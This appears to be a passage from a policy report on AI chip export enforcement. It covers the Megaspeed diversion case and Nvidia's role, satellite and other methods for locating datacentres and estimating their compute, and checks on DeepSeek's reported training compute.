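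| Over $4.8 billion | Speedmatrix's purchases of AI processors and servers, from the *New York Times* | June 2024 to February 2026 |
| About $4.2 billion | Prepayments by an Alibaba subsidiary to Megaspeed and other companies, from Reuters | By November 2026 |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts in Megaspeed's internal approvals, from Reuters | 2024 and 2025 |

The first three sums come from trade records, which are good evidence that the hardware reached Malaysia but don't show where it went next. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2025 investigation claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. The Arabic and Vietnamese accounts of the *New York Times* article are more careful, giving $2 billion as the value of what Megaspeed bought and describing the onward shipment only as a suspicion.

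With the larger purchases, the maximum number of chips that Megaspeed could have diverted is more than twice what Epoch AI's list implies, though some of the hardware arrived in early 2026 and the minimum is still zero. The list's figure for Megaspeed, 111,000 H100-equivalents, probably reflects the purchases known in 2025, since $2 billion would buy about 112,000 at the Supermicro prices that Epoch AI applied to the gap in Malaysian trade records. At the same prices, $4.8 billion would buy about 270,000.

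Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* relays Reuters' review of 110 internal approvals, covering equipment orders, customer deposits, datacentre agreements and loans. The same servers could appear in more than one of these categories, so the $13.3 billion total may overstate the hardware involved. Several of the largest entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary. They include a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

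Both entries work out at about $3.45 million per system. That is far more than an eight-chip server costs, so these were presumably full racks, which commonly hold 72 Blackwell chips. If so, the 440 systems would contain about 32,000 chips. The deposit per system nearly equals the order price, which suggests that Alibaba's subsidiary was funding roughly the full cost of the machines.

That matters for the second possible offence, because a customer that pays for hardware in advance looks more like the real buyer. Corporate records add to the suspicion, as they show that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment and other assets to Apex as security under an agreement of June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. But taking assets as security does not make a lender their owner. A person familiar with the payments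 told Reuters that such arrangements are common between datacentre companies and their customers, and Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

The deposits and the pledge don't show that any chips entered China. The internal approvals don't show who ultimately used the computing power, or whether Chinese companies used it remotely.

### The intelligence on Alice Huang

According to CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, the NSA separately took an interest in Alice Huang herself and obtained an intercept that also involved an American. The agency had masked the American's name with a general description, as its rules generally require. Officials then had the name unmasked, which identified the American as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

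CNN reported on 13 November 2026 that the intercepts indicated an affair between the two, which Jensen Huang had by then acknowledged. The relationship bears on national security because a foreign intelligence service could have used it to learn about Nvidia's products and plans, or to influence its sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent senior officials a classified memo on the matter. The memo reportedly drew on a CIA report but stated its findings more assertively than the CIA had, which may have led readers to think the agencies were surer than they were. Outsiders can't compare the wording because both documents are classified.

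American officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited her. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's summary of the CNN report. Two sources told Reuters that she was probably an "asset", someone who shared information, rather than a fully trained spy. They said the agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. "Asset" could describe a businesswoman who occasionally answered an official's questions, or one who took instructions on whom to meet and what to buy.

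The intercept, as reported, is evidence about Alice Huang's relationship with the ministry, not about whether chips were diverted. She could have been a source for the ministry while every server stayed in Malaysia, and a company can smuggle servers without a spy's help. To connect her to diversion, investigators would need other evidence, such as shipping instructions or messages about a buyer in China.

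By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had announced no charges against Alice Huang or Megaspeed. Reuters has been unable to reach her. China calls the spying allegations groundless. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that she left on 30 August 2025. It has also hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*.

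Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive 11 days later. In a statement to House committees on 1 December, he said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information, had not believed she was a spy, and had never received a defensive briefing about her. In a defensive briefing, officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to get close to them. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* prints the statement in full.

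Singh reports in *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had suspected her for a year without warning Nvidia. But the *New York Times* had reported that US officials told Nvidia about their concerns over Megaspeed after the 2024 site visit. Both accounts could be true if officials warned Nvidia about Megaspeed's purchases but not about the suspected link to Chinese intelligence. They may have held that back because anything they told Jensen Huang could have reached her.

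### What Singapore found

Singapore's police ran their own investigation under Singaporean law. In late summer 2025 they questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. They investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The government has since barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

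The police were investigating whether Megaspeed's former chief executive had made false declarations. This was in one respect an easier question than where the chips went, because a lie to a supplier can be a crime wherever the goods end up. The warning was therefore not a finding that the chips stayed out of China. It is still relevant to the American case, because who controlled Megaspeed matters under US rules, and she had given misleading answers about her role in the company.

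Li Ming, a Chinese citizen close to Alice Huang, is on bail in Singapore on charges of making false statements to Supermicro about who was buying equipment and where it would end up. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had helped run Megaspeed's operations, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*, but the charges don't mention the company.

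In March 2025, Singapore was struggling to establish where the servers in a fraud case, possibly the same one, had ended up. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Singapore could examine what the buyers had told their suppliers, but it needed other governments' help to trace the servers abroad.

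### A case that did reach court

The departments' joint statement on Megaspeed also said that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

In the best known of these cases, three men, including Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, face charges over the company's servers. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, the FBI alleges that they conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers. The men allegedly passed the servers off as orders for Southeast Asia and then sold them to China. Prosecutors have said that Supermicro itself is not under investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in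 escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. By August 2026, the case had also implicated an Nvidia employee.

The allegations still have to be proved in court, but they are much more specific than anything made public about Megaspeed. In the indictment, prosecutors put a value on the servers they say reached China and accuse named people of lying about where the servers were going. Some of those people worked for an American company, whose records investigators could obtain with ordinary legal orders. Megaspeed's managers, servers and most of its direct customers were abroad. Renting to Chinese companies was also legal, so investigators could find large Chinese payments and a misleading executive without proof of a crime.

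### Why warnings did not lead to action

BIS can put a company on its Entity List without proof of a crime, but it did not add Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, more than two years after BIS officials saw the boxed equipment. Senator Cotton's office (2025) had already published a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, dated 13 October 2025, that called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries. This claim went further than the evidence then available, but after the letter Lutnick's department could hardly have overlooked the company.

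Part of the explanation may be that Commerce restricted its own investigators. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that after Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Teter asked whether the bureau had been involved, which it hadn't. In the following weeks, according to the article, BIS staff learned that they had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule that applied to no other chipmaker. They also had orders not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in communications outside the bureau.

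The first restriction gave a political appointee control over access to the most important source of sales records. The second may have done more damage, because investigators who can't name a company have trouble asking a server maker what it sold to that company, a freight firm what it carried, or a datacentre landlord which racks the company rents.

Teter also contacted BIS employees directly and asked one for a meeting. The employee declined, and Teter replied that Kessler had allowed him to approach staff. When the employees forwarded the exchange, Kessler told them to keep handling the case according to the rules.

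Nobody has shown that Teter asked for the restrictions, and the sources did not know whether he had made any specific request about the investigation. Nvidia says he was unaware of the affair when he called. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". The order of events suggests that the call may have led to the restrictions, but Kessler could have had his own reasons for controlling contact with a company that was negotiating with the government over sales to China.

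The Justice Department then asked BIS to pause its work, which stopped the administrative case almost entirely. According to the same people, BIS already had enough evidence to act and has made no progress since. Prosecutors often ask regulators to wait because a public sanction can alert suspects and give defence lawyers an early look at the evidence. That argument was weaker than usual here because agents had interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025 and the *New York Times* had made the inquiry public by October. Meanwhile, Speedmatrix's shipments reportedly continued until about February 2026.

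Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured blacklisting Megaspeed for months but Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access*. Two days later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that his department had delayed action despite "repeated national security warnings".

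Cantwell's letter also cited reports that Commerce had suspended its administrative investigation in 2025 without an interim ban on exports. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* describes the letter in more detail. Suspending the investigation without a ban seems to be the most important failure in the case. A ban would have protected against further diversion while prosecutors worked, and BIS could have lifted it if the suspicion proved wrong.

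She also suggested financial motives. The government takes a 25 per cent fee on certain Nvidia chips sold to China, which she argued gives it an incentive to approve exports. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick led and his sons now run, reportedly held a $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia when he was nominated. These are reasons to investigate, but they don't establish why Commerce waited. Lutnick's spokesperson declined to comment on the letter.

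Another explanation may be that Commerce was reluctant to use the Entity List in general, on top of anything specific to Nvidia. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Commerce had last added companies to the list in October 2025, about 13 months before the Megaspeed decision. It had also suspended a rule that automatically covered majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

The listing came ten days after Bessent's complaint, which suggests that political pressure mattered more than new evidence. It covered seven companies: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries including Speedmatrix, a Thai subsidiary and Alibaba's Apex. BIS will probably refuse any licence applications to supply them. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain "why this took so long", according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over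 Nvidia scandal*. House Democrats had already begun investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

### Two accounts before Congress

In his statement on 1 December, Jensen Huang said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". He also said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The two Republican chairmen who led the questioning were not satisfied, and Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase has legal weight because US export rules treat conscious disregard of known facts as a form of knowledge. Even if Nvidia sincerely trusted Megaspeed, that might not be a complete defence if it had ignored clear warnings.

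Two days later Senator Elizabeth Warren told a Senate hearing that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in datacentres and in a Shanghai project. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her saying that Huang had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She was relying on press reports, and the contract records Reuters published that week do not show any hardware reaching China.

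Serial numbers could settle the disagreement. If investigators obtained the serial number of a server in Shanghai, its manufacturer could look up the original sale. A record of a sale to Speedmatrix would show that at least one machine had moved. Prosecutors would still have to prove who sent it and what they knew.

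## Finding large datacentres from satellite images

The officials investigating Megaspeed had addresses to visit, but an agency that only suspects there is a datacentre in a country has to find the building first. Private researchers do this with commercial satellite images and public documents, and they have published their methods. Their results are roughly the minimum a government could find, since intelligence agencies also have their own satellites and sources.

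### From a news report to a building

Analysts seldom start their search for datacentres with satellite images. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI datacentres, finds candidates through company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media. For example, its researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had datacentres in Mississippi. They knew which county to search, so they looked over satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw that the buildings there matched an Amazon datacentre they had already identified in Indiana.

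If the images are inconclusive, the researchers look for permits. An American datacentre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Companies often buy enough backup capacity to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI datacentres, some of which have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

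Three features together distinguish an AI datacentre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size usually has only lorries and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The features vary by country. In China, for example, the substation is often in its own building, with only the cables visible.

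Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten metres per pixel, which is enough to see a construction site appear. An analyst needs a resolution of 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. Companies sell pictures this sharp, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an idea of how much computing equipment is inside. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

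IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that goes to servers and networking. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

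Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists how much water the towers can handle, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under the standard conversion.

Epoch AI estimates that about 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so it may be less accurate for new sites. The biggest errors come from misidentifying equipment. At a Microsoft datacentre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model does not cover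 Amazon's standard datacentres, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

Analysts therefore look for other evidence of a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, based on evidence including company statements, cooling equipment and the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

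The size of a substation can also help in estimating a datacentre's power capacity. At Colossus, one of xAI's datacentres in Memphis, the local utility had published a picture labelling one planned substation as 150 megawatts. Another substation on the site is roughly the same size, which suggests a similar capacity, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. This matches the utility's announcement that it was building a substation to supply another 150 megawatts. The estimate from the cooling equipment at Colossus was much less precise, at about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. The study is not an independent test of the method, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images.

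### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to chips, the analyst divides:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 for servers without Nvidia chips. At that factor, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 82,000 chips of 700 watts each.

The difficulty is knowing which chips a datacentre contains. Owners occasionally disclose this. Otherwise, Epoch AI assumes that a building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 84,000 per 100 megawatts. Its projection for the third quarter of 2028, when the site should have more of Google's newer chips, works out at about 229,000 per 100 megawatts. An analyst who measured the power exactly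 but assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of almost three, which is much more than the usual error from the cooling model.

### How much of the world's computing power analysts have located

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 large sites in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or around 15 per cent. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten applied the same 15 per cent to a newer world total of 20.2 million.

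Coverage has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a 16 September 2026 update that put coverage at 44 per cent of global AI computing power, across 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI had raised this to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because both the sites' computing power and the world total are estimates.

Most of the sites are still in the United States, and Epoch AI says it could be missing many datacentres below 100 megawatts that together hold a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI chose its sites mainly because they were large and someone had written about them, so an agency can't infer from the 46 per cent what share of secret sites it would find.

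### Watching a site under construction

Satellite images are most useful when the analyst already knows where to look. In October 2024 Khazna, a datacentre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists study found that a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported the claim by showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

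On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and in late August part of the foundations at the eastern end was still bare. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also promised that the datacentre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, which the images made look impossible months in advance. The company later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

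In satellite images taken before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may indicate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Finding datacentres from scratch is much less likely to succeed, according to the study. Even the sites it mainly covers, those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, may look too generic for an analyst to recognise without knowing the location. Finished sites also change less, so they attract less attention.

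### How small a site analysts can recognise

In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested how small a datacentre a classifier could identify. The classifier was a program that labels satellite images as showing a datacentre or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every datacentre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

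Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the number of larger sites in the sample or the false-positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labelled as datacentres. If Clymer tested 20 large sites and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 100 sites, it could be no higher than about 3 per cent. The false-positive rate matters because a classifier that labelled every large building a datacentre would also find every site above 10 megawatts.

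The 10-megawatt limit is also imprecise. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample apparently contained no sites between that and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might work well at 6 megawatts or fail completely. It missed all four small sites, but that result is still compatible with a true detection rate of about half for sites of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the limit to cooling. They assume that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts, a round figure that is on the low side for actual H100s. The chips and their servers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. At this size, large ground-level cooling towers or water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense, and they are out of proportion to such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings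 larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of the rest.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 1 megawatt of power. Equipment makers' designs for datacentres of this size use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. An analyst who already suspected the building might notice that it had more cooling than it should, but it would not stand out in an image of a whole town.

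A datacentre with 100 H100-equivalents needs about 100 kilowatts and fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor condensers look like those of the ordinary packaged air-conditioning systems that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have, so an analyst would see nothing that identifies it as a datacentre.

These sizes depend on the chips, because the limit is on power and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, a 10-megawatt site would have about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A rival with the best chips could therefore fit more than twice as much computing capacity under the same limit.

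### False alarms in a national search

Suppose that a country has a million commercial buildings and that 100 of them are AI datacentres above 10 megawatts. Suppose also that a classifier finds all 100. The number of false alarms then depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged buildings that are AI datacentres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
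| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | 50 per cent |

Large datacentres are so rare that even if a classifier correctly rejects 99 per cent of ordinary buildings, 99 out of every 100 buildings it flags would be something else. Searching for cooling towers alone has the same problem. If 3 per cent of the smaller buildings have one, the search would turn up about 30,000 buildings, so the analyst has to look for towers that are unusually large for the building.

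With enough money and staff, a government could probably check 10,000 buildings in satellite images. At half an hour per building, one analyst would need about two and a half years, and a team could finish in a few months. New high-resolution images of all the buildings would cost millions of dollars. However, the government could not send inspectors or recruit informants at 10,000 addresses, so it needs another way to shorten the list.

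Published tests of automatic recognition suggest that false alarms would be common. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested general-purpose models for satellite data on ten types of infrastructure. For datacentres, the models had F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real datacentres found with the share of positive answers that were correct, so a model that found half the datacentres and was wrong in half of its positive answers would score 0.5. *Infra-Bench CLS* trained only a simple final step on top of each model, so a system built for the purpose could do better. But datacentres are much rarer in a real country than in such a test, which would make false alarms more common.

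### Power records, heat, network traffic and vibration

Electricity records are the most obvious way to shorten the list, because a datacentre draws a high and fairly steady load around the clock, while most commercial buildings use far less power at night. If checking them removed 95 per cent of the false alarms in the middle row of the table and no real sites, 50 false alarms and 100 datacentres would remain.

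The result would be worse in practice, because some buildings that look like datacentres from above also use electricity like datacentres. A chip factory, for example, has both heavy cooling and a steady load, so the two kinds of evidence are not independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as if they were. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Electricity records are of little use below 1 megawatt, because many cold stores, hotels and telephone exchanges have similar loads.

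Access is the larger problem, because an agency needs the power company to cooperate or must get its records some other way. A government can order its own utilities to cooperate, but not another country's. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

Heat is easier to observe without permission. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite pictures with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that they show when a datacentre has started operating, often days or weeks before its operator announces it. This is advertising, and SatVu also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks both infrared and visible light. The basic idea is sound, though, because a finished but empty building looks much the same as a working one in an ordinary picture, but only the working one gives off much heat.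 Factories are also warm, so heat is better for checking a suspected datacentre than for finding one.

Drones and planes can take closer pictures than satellites, and from an angle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial pictures of xAI's Colossus datacentre showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the permits offered to xAI covered only 15. But a foreign government can refuse aircraft access to its airspace. US agencies also face legal limits on flying over domestic sites or pointing satellites at them.

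Intercepting a datacentre's external network traffic would reveal little about training, because the huge amounts of data that chips exchange while training a model stay inside the datacentre. An agency would see only occasional transfers, such as a dataset arriving or a copy of the model leaving. It would also need access to the network, and the operator can avoid using an outside connection for training altogether.

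Ground sensors can detect vibration and noise from compressors and fans, and electromagnetic emissions from the computers. They may be especially useful for an underground site, where satellite images show only the entrance. However, someone has to place them nearby, so the agency must already suspect the site.

None of these methods replaces inspecting a site in person. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking the companies that supply datacentres, since an operator has to buy many specialised components besides the chips. A chiller manufacturer, for example, may know about a site that the press has not reported.

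### Whose chips they are and what they run

A datacentre found in satellite images may not be full of AI chips. Older datacentres, which store files and run websites, also have cooling, generators and substations. The best external clue is the amount of cooling relative to the size of the building, because racks of AI chips produce much more heat than racks of ordinary servers. But heavy cooling indicates only that the building could support AI chips. The owner may have installed it long before the chips arrived, or may never fill the building.

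Analysts identify a datacentre's owner from documents. A permit or a company report may name the owner of the building, who may not own the chips. The user is even harder to identify, because the rental arrangements for a given building are often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips and a permit confirmed the cooling capacity, Epoch AI marks Google's own AI laboratory as only a "speculative" user.

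Satellite images can show at most that the chips are busy, not what they are computing, because fans turn and vapour rises whatever the workload. Cooling capacity does not show how heavily a site is being used either. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 datacentres in its database typically consume 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Testing the method on China

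Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, counted more than 250 AI datacentres that China had built or planned. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that in 2023 China had only 60 "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for datacentres dedicated to AI, along with 633 large and hyperscale datacentres and 14 national supercomputing centres. The number of AI datacentres has certainly grown since then, but the two counts don't show by how much, because the first includes planned datacentres that may never open and the definitions probably differ.

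A count of sites is also a poor measure of computing power. If China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were spread evenly over 250 sites, each would have 8,000, which is below Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000. In reality, some sites are much larger and others are tiny, unfinished or empty.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* examines in detail a large Huawei datacentre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It follows the site from October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones. Only two of the zones later acquired enough cooling for AI chips, so Epoch AI could tell the AI buildings from the rest of the campus.

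Satellite images also showed roughly when each building started working. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the picture. The first building had these traces in June 2025, when Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power at 19,000 H100-equivalents. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building's cooling towers, but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans had coloured traces, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by August, which brought the estimate to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI datacentre in the world.

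The estimate of computing power is less certain than the timeline. Epoch AI inferred that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It also multiplied the capacity of the buildings by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area. Satellite images cannot show what share is in use in Huawei's own halls. If all the racks there were in use, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

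Huawei's chips are less efficient, which makes datacentres that use them easier to see. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, compared with 1.2 at Omaha. A Chinese site with 8,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio would need about 17 megawatts, well above Clymer's limit. US export controls may therefore have the side effect of making Chinese AI datacentres more visible for as long as China depends on such chips.

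Horinger is good evidence that analysts can measure a Chinese datacentre from abroad, but not that they can find one that China wants to keep secret. The project began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI also used company disclosures and a local government announcement. The site is equal to only about 4 per cent of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. An agency would need to measure at least a dozen sites of this size to account for half of that stock, and many more if most of the chips are in smaller buildings.

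### Sites that someone is trying to hide

All of these limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A government trying to hide one could weaken or remove many of the signals that analysts rely on. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They regard this conclusion as very uncertain and do not test it. A fair test would need deliberately hidden datacentres that the researchers already knew about.

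A government might spread a training run over several smaller hidden sites instead of using one large one. Scher and Thiergart give groups of around 5,000 chips as an example. A site with 5,000 H100s would need about 7 megawatts, and Clymer's sample apparently had no datacentres in that range. The ledger of chip owners contains no addresses, but it remains useful partly because it can show that chips are missing when nobody has found the building.

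Intelligence agencies may do considerably better. They can combine sharper images with intercepted messages and human sources, and a single engineer who has worked at a site could tell them where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on one piece of open research and that agencies may have capabilities it doesn't reflect. The United States does not publish what its reconnaissance satellites can detect, so outsiders can't tell whether the real limit for an American agency is 10 megawatts, 3 or less than 1.

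## How much computing power DeepSeek had, and how anyone could tell

An agency that has found a datacentre and counted its chips still doesn't know how good a model the owner can build with them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed this on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering and came close to the best American models. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the intelligence community had been "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. He also thought the agencies were doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had penetrated few Chinese technology companies.

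### One training run and a whole stock of chips

DeepSeek had described its hardware a month earlier, in its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, in 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many news stories gave it as the whole cost of the model.

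SemiAnalysis instead estimated DeepSeek's total stock at about 50,000 Hopper chips, made up of roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. It thought the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Because the H20 is much weaker than the H100, those 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s.

Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek reported the cost of renting chips for one successful training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the purchase price of all the hardware the company might use for experiments, failed runs and answering users' questions. V3's published chip-hours are only about 1.3 per cent of what 24,500 H100-equivalents would provide in a year. But SemiAnalysis published no purchase records, so its estimate is much harder to check than DeepSeek's.

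### From a model to chip-hours

Analysts can test a developer's account of a training run with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

chip-hours = training operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's answers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

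V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, because it sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised "experts", as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains. An analyst who used the full 671 billion would overestimate the training operations by a factor of 18.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the sum is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but no training run keeps its chips working at full speed. The share of that speed it achieves is the utilisation:

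| Utilisation | H800-hours | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4.6 million | 94 |
| 35 per cent | 2.6 million | 54 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 million | 38 |

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours for this stage of training, which implies a believable utilisation of just under 35 per cent. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form, and the H800's top speed is twice as high in that form. Measured against that speed, utilisation was only about 17 per cent. This is low, but it suggests that the reported hours were more than enough for the training.

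The calculation therefore supports DeepSeek's claim about the final run, if the inputs are right. Anyone can check the size of the model, because DeepSeek published the weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens. Training on twice as many tokens would have taken twice as many chip-hours.

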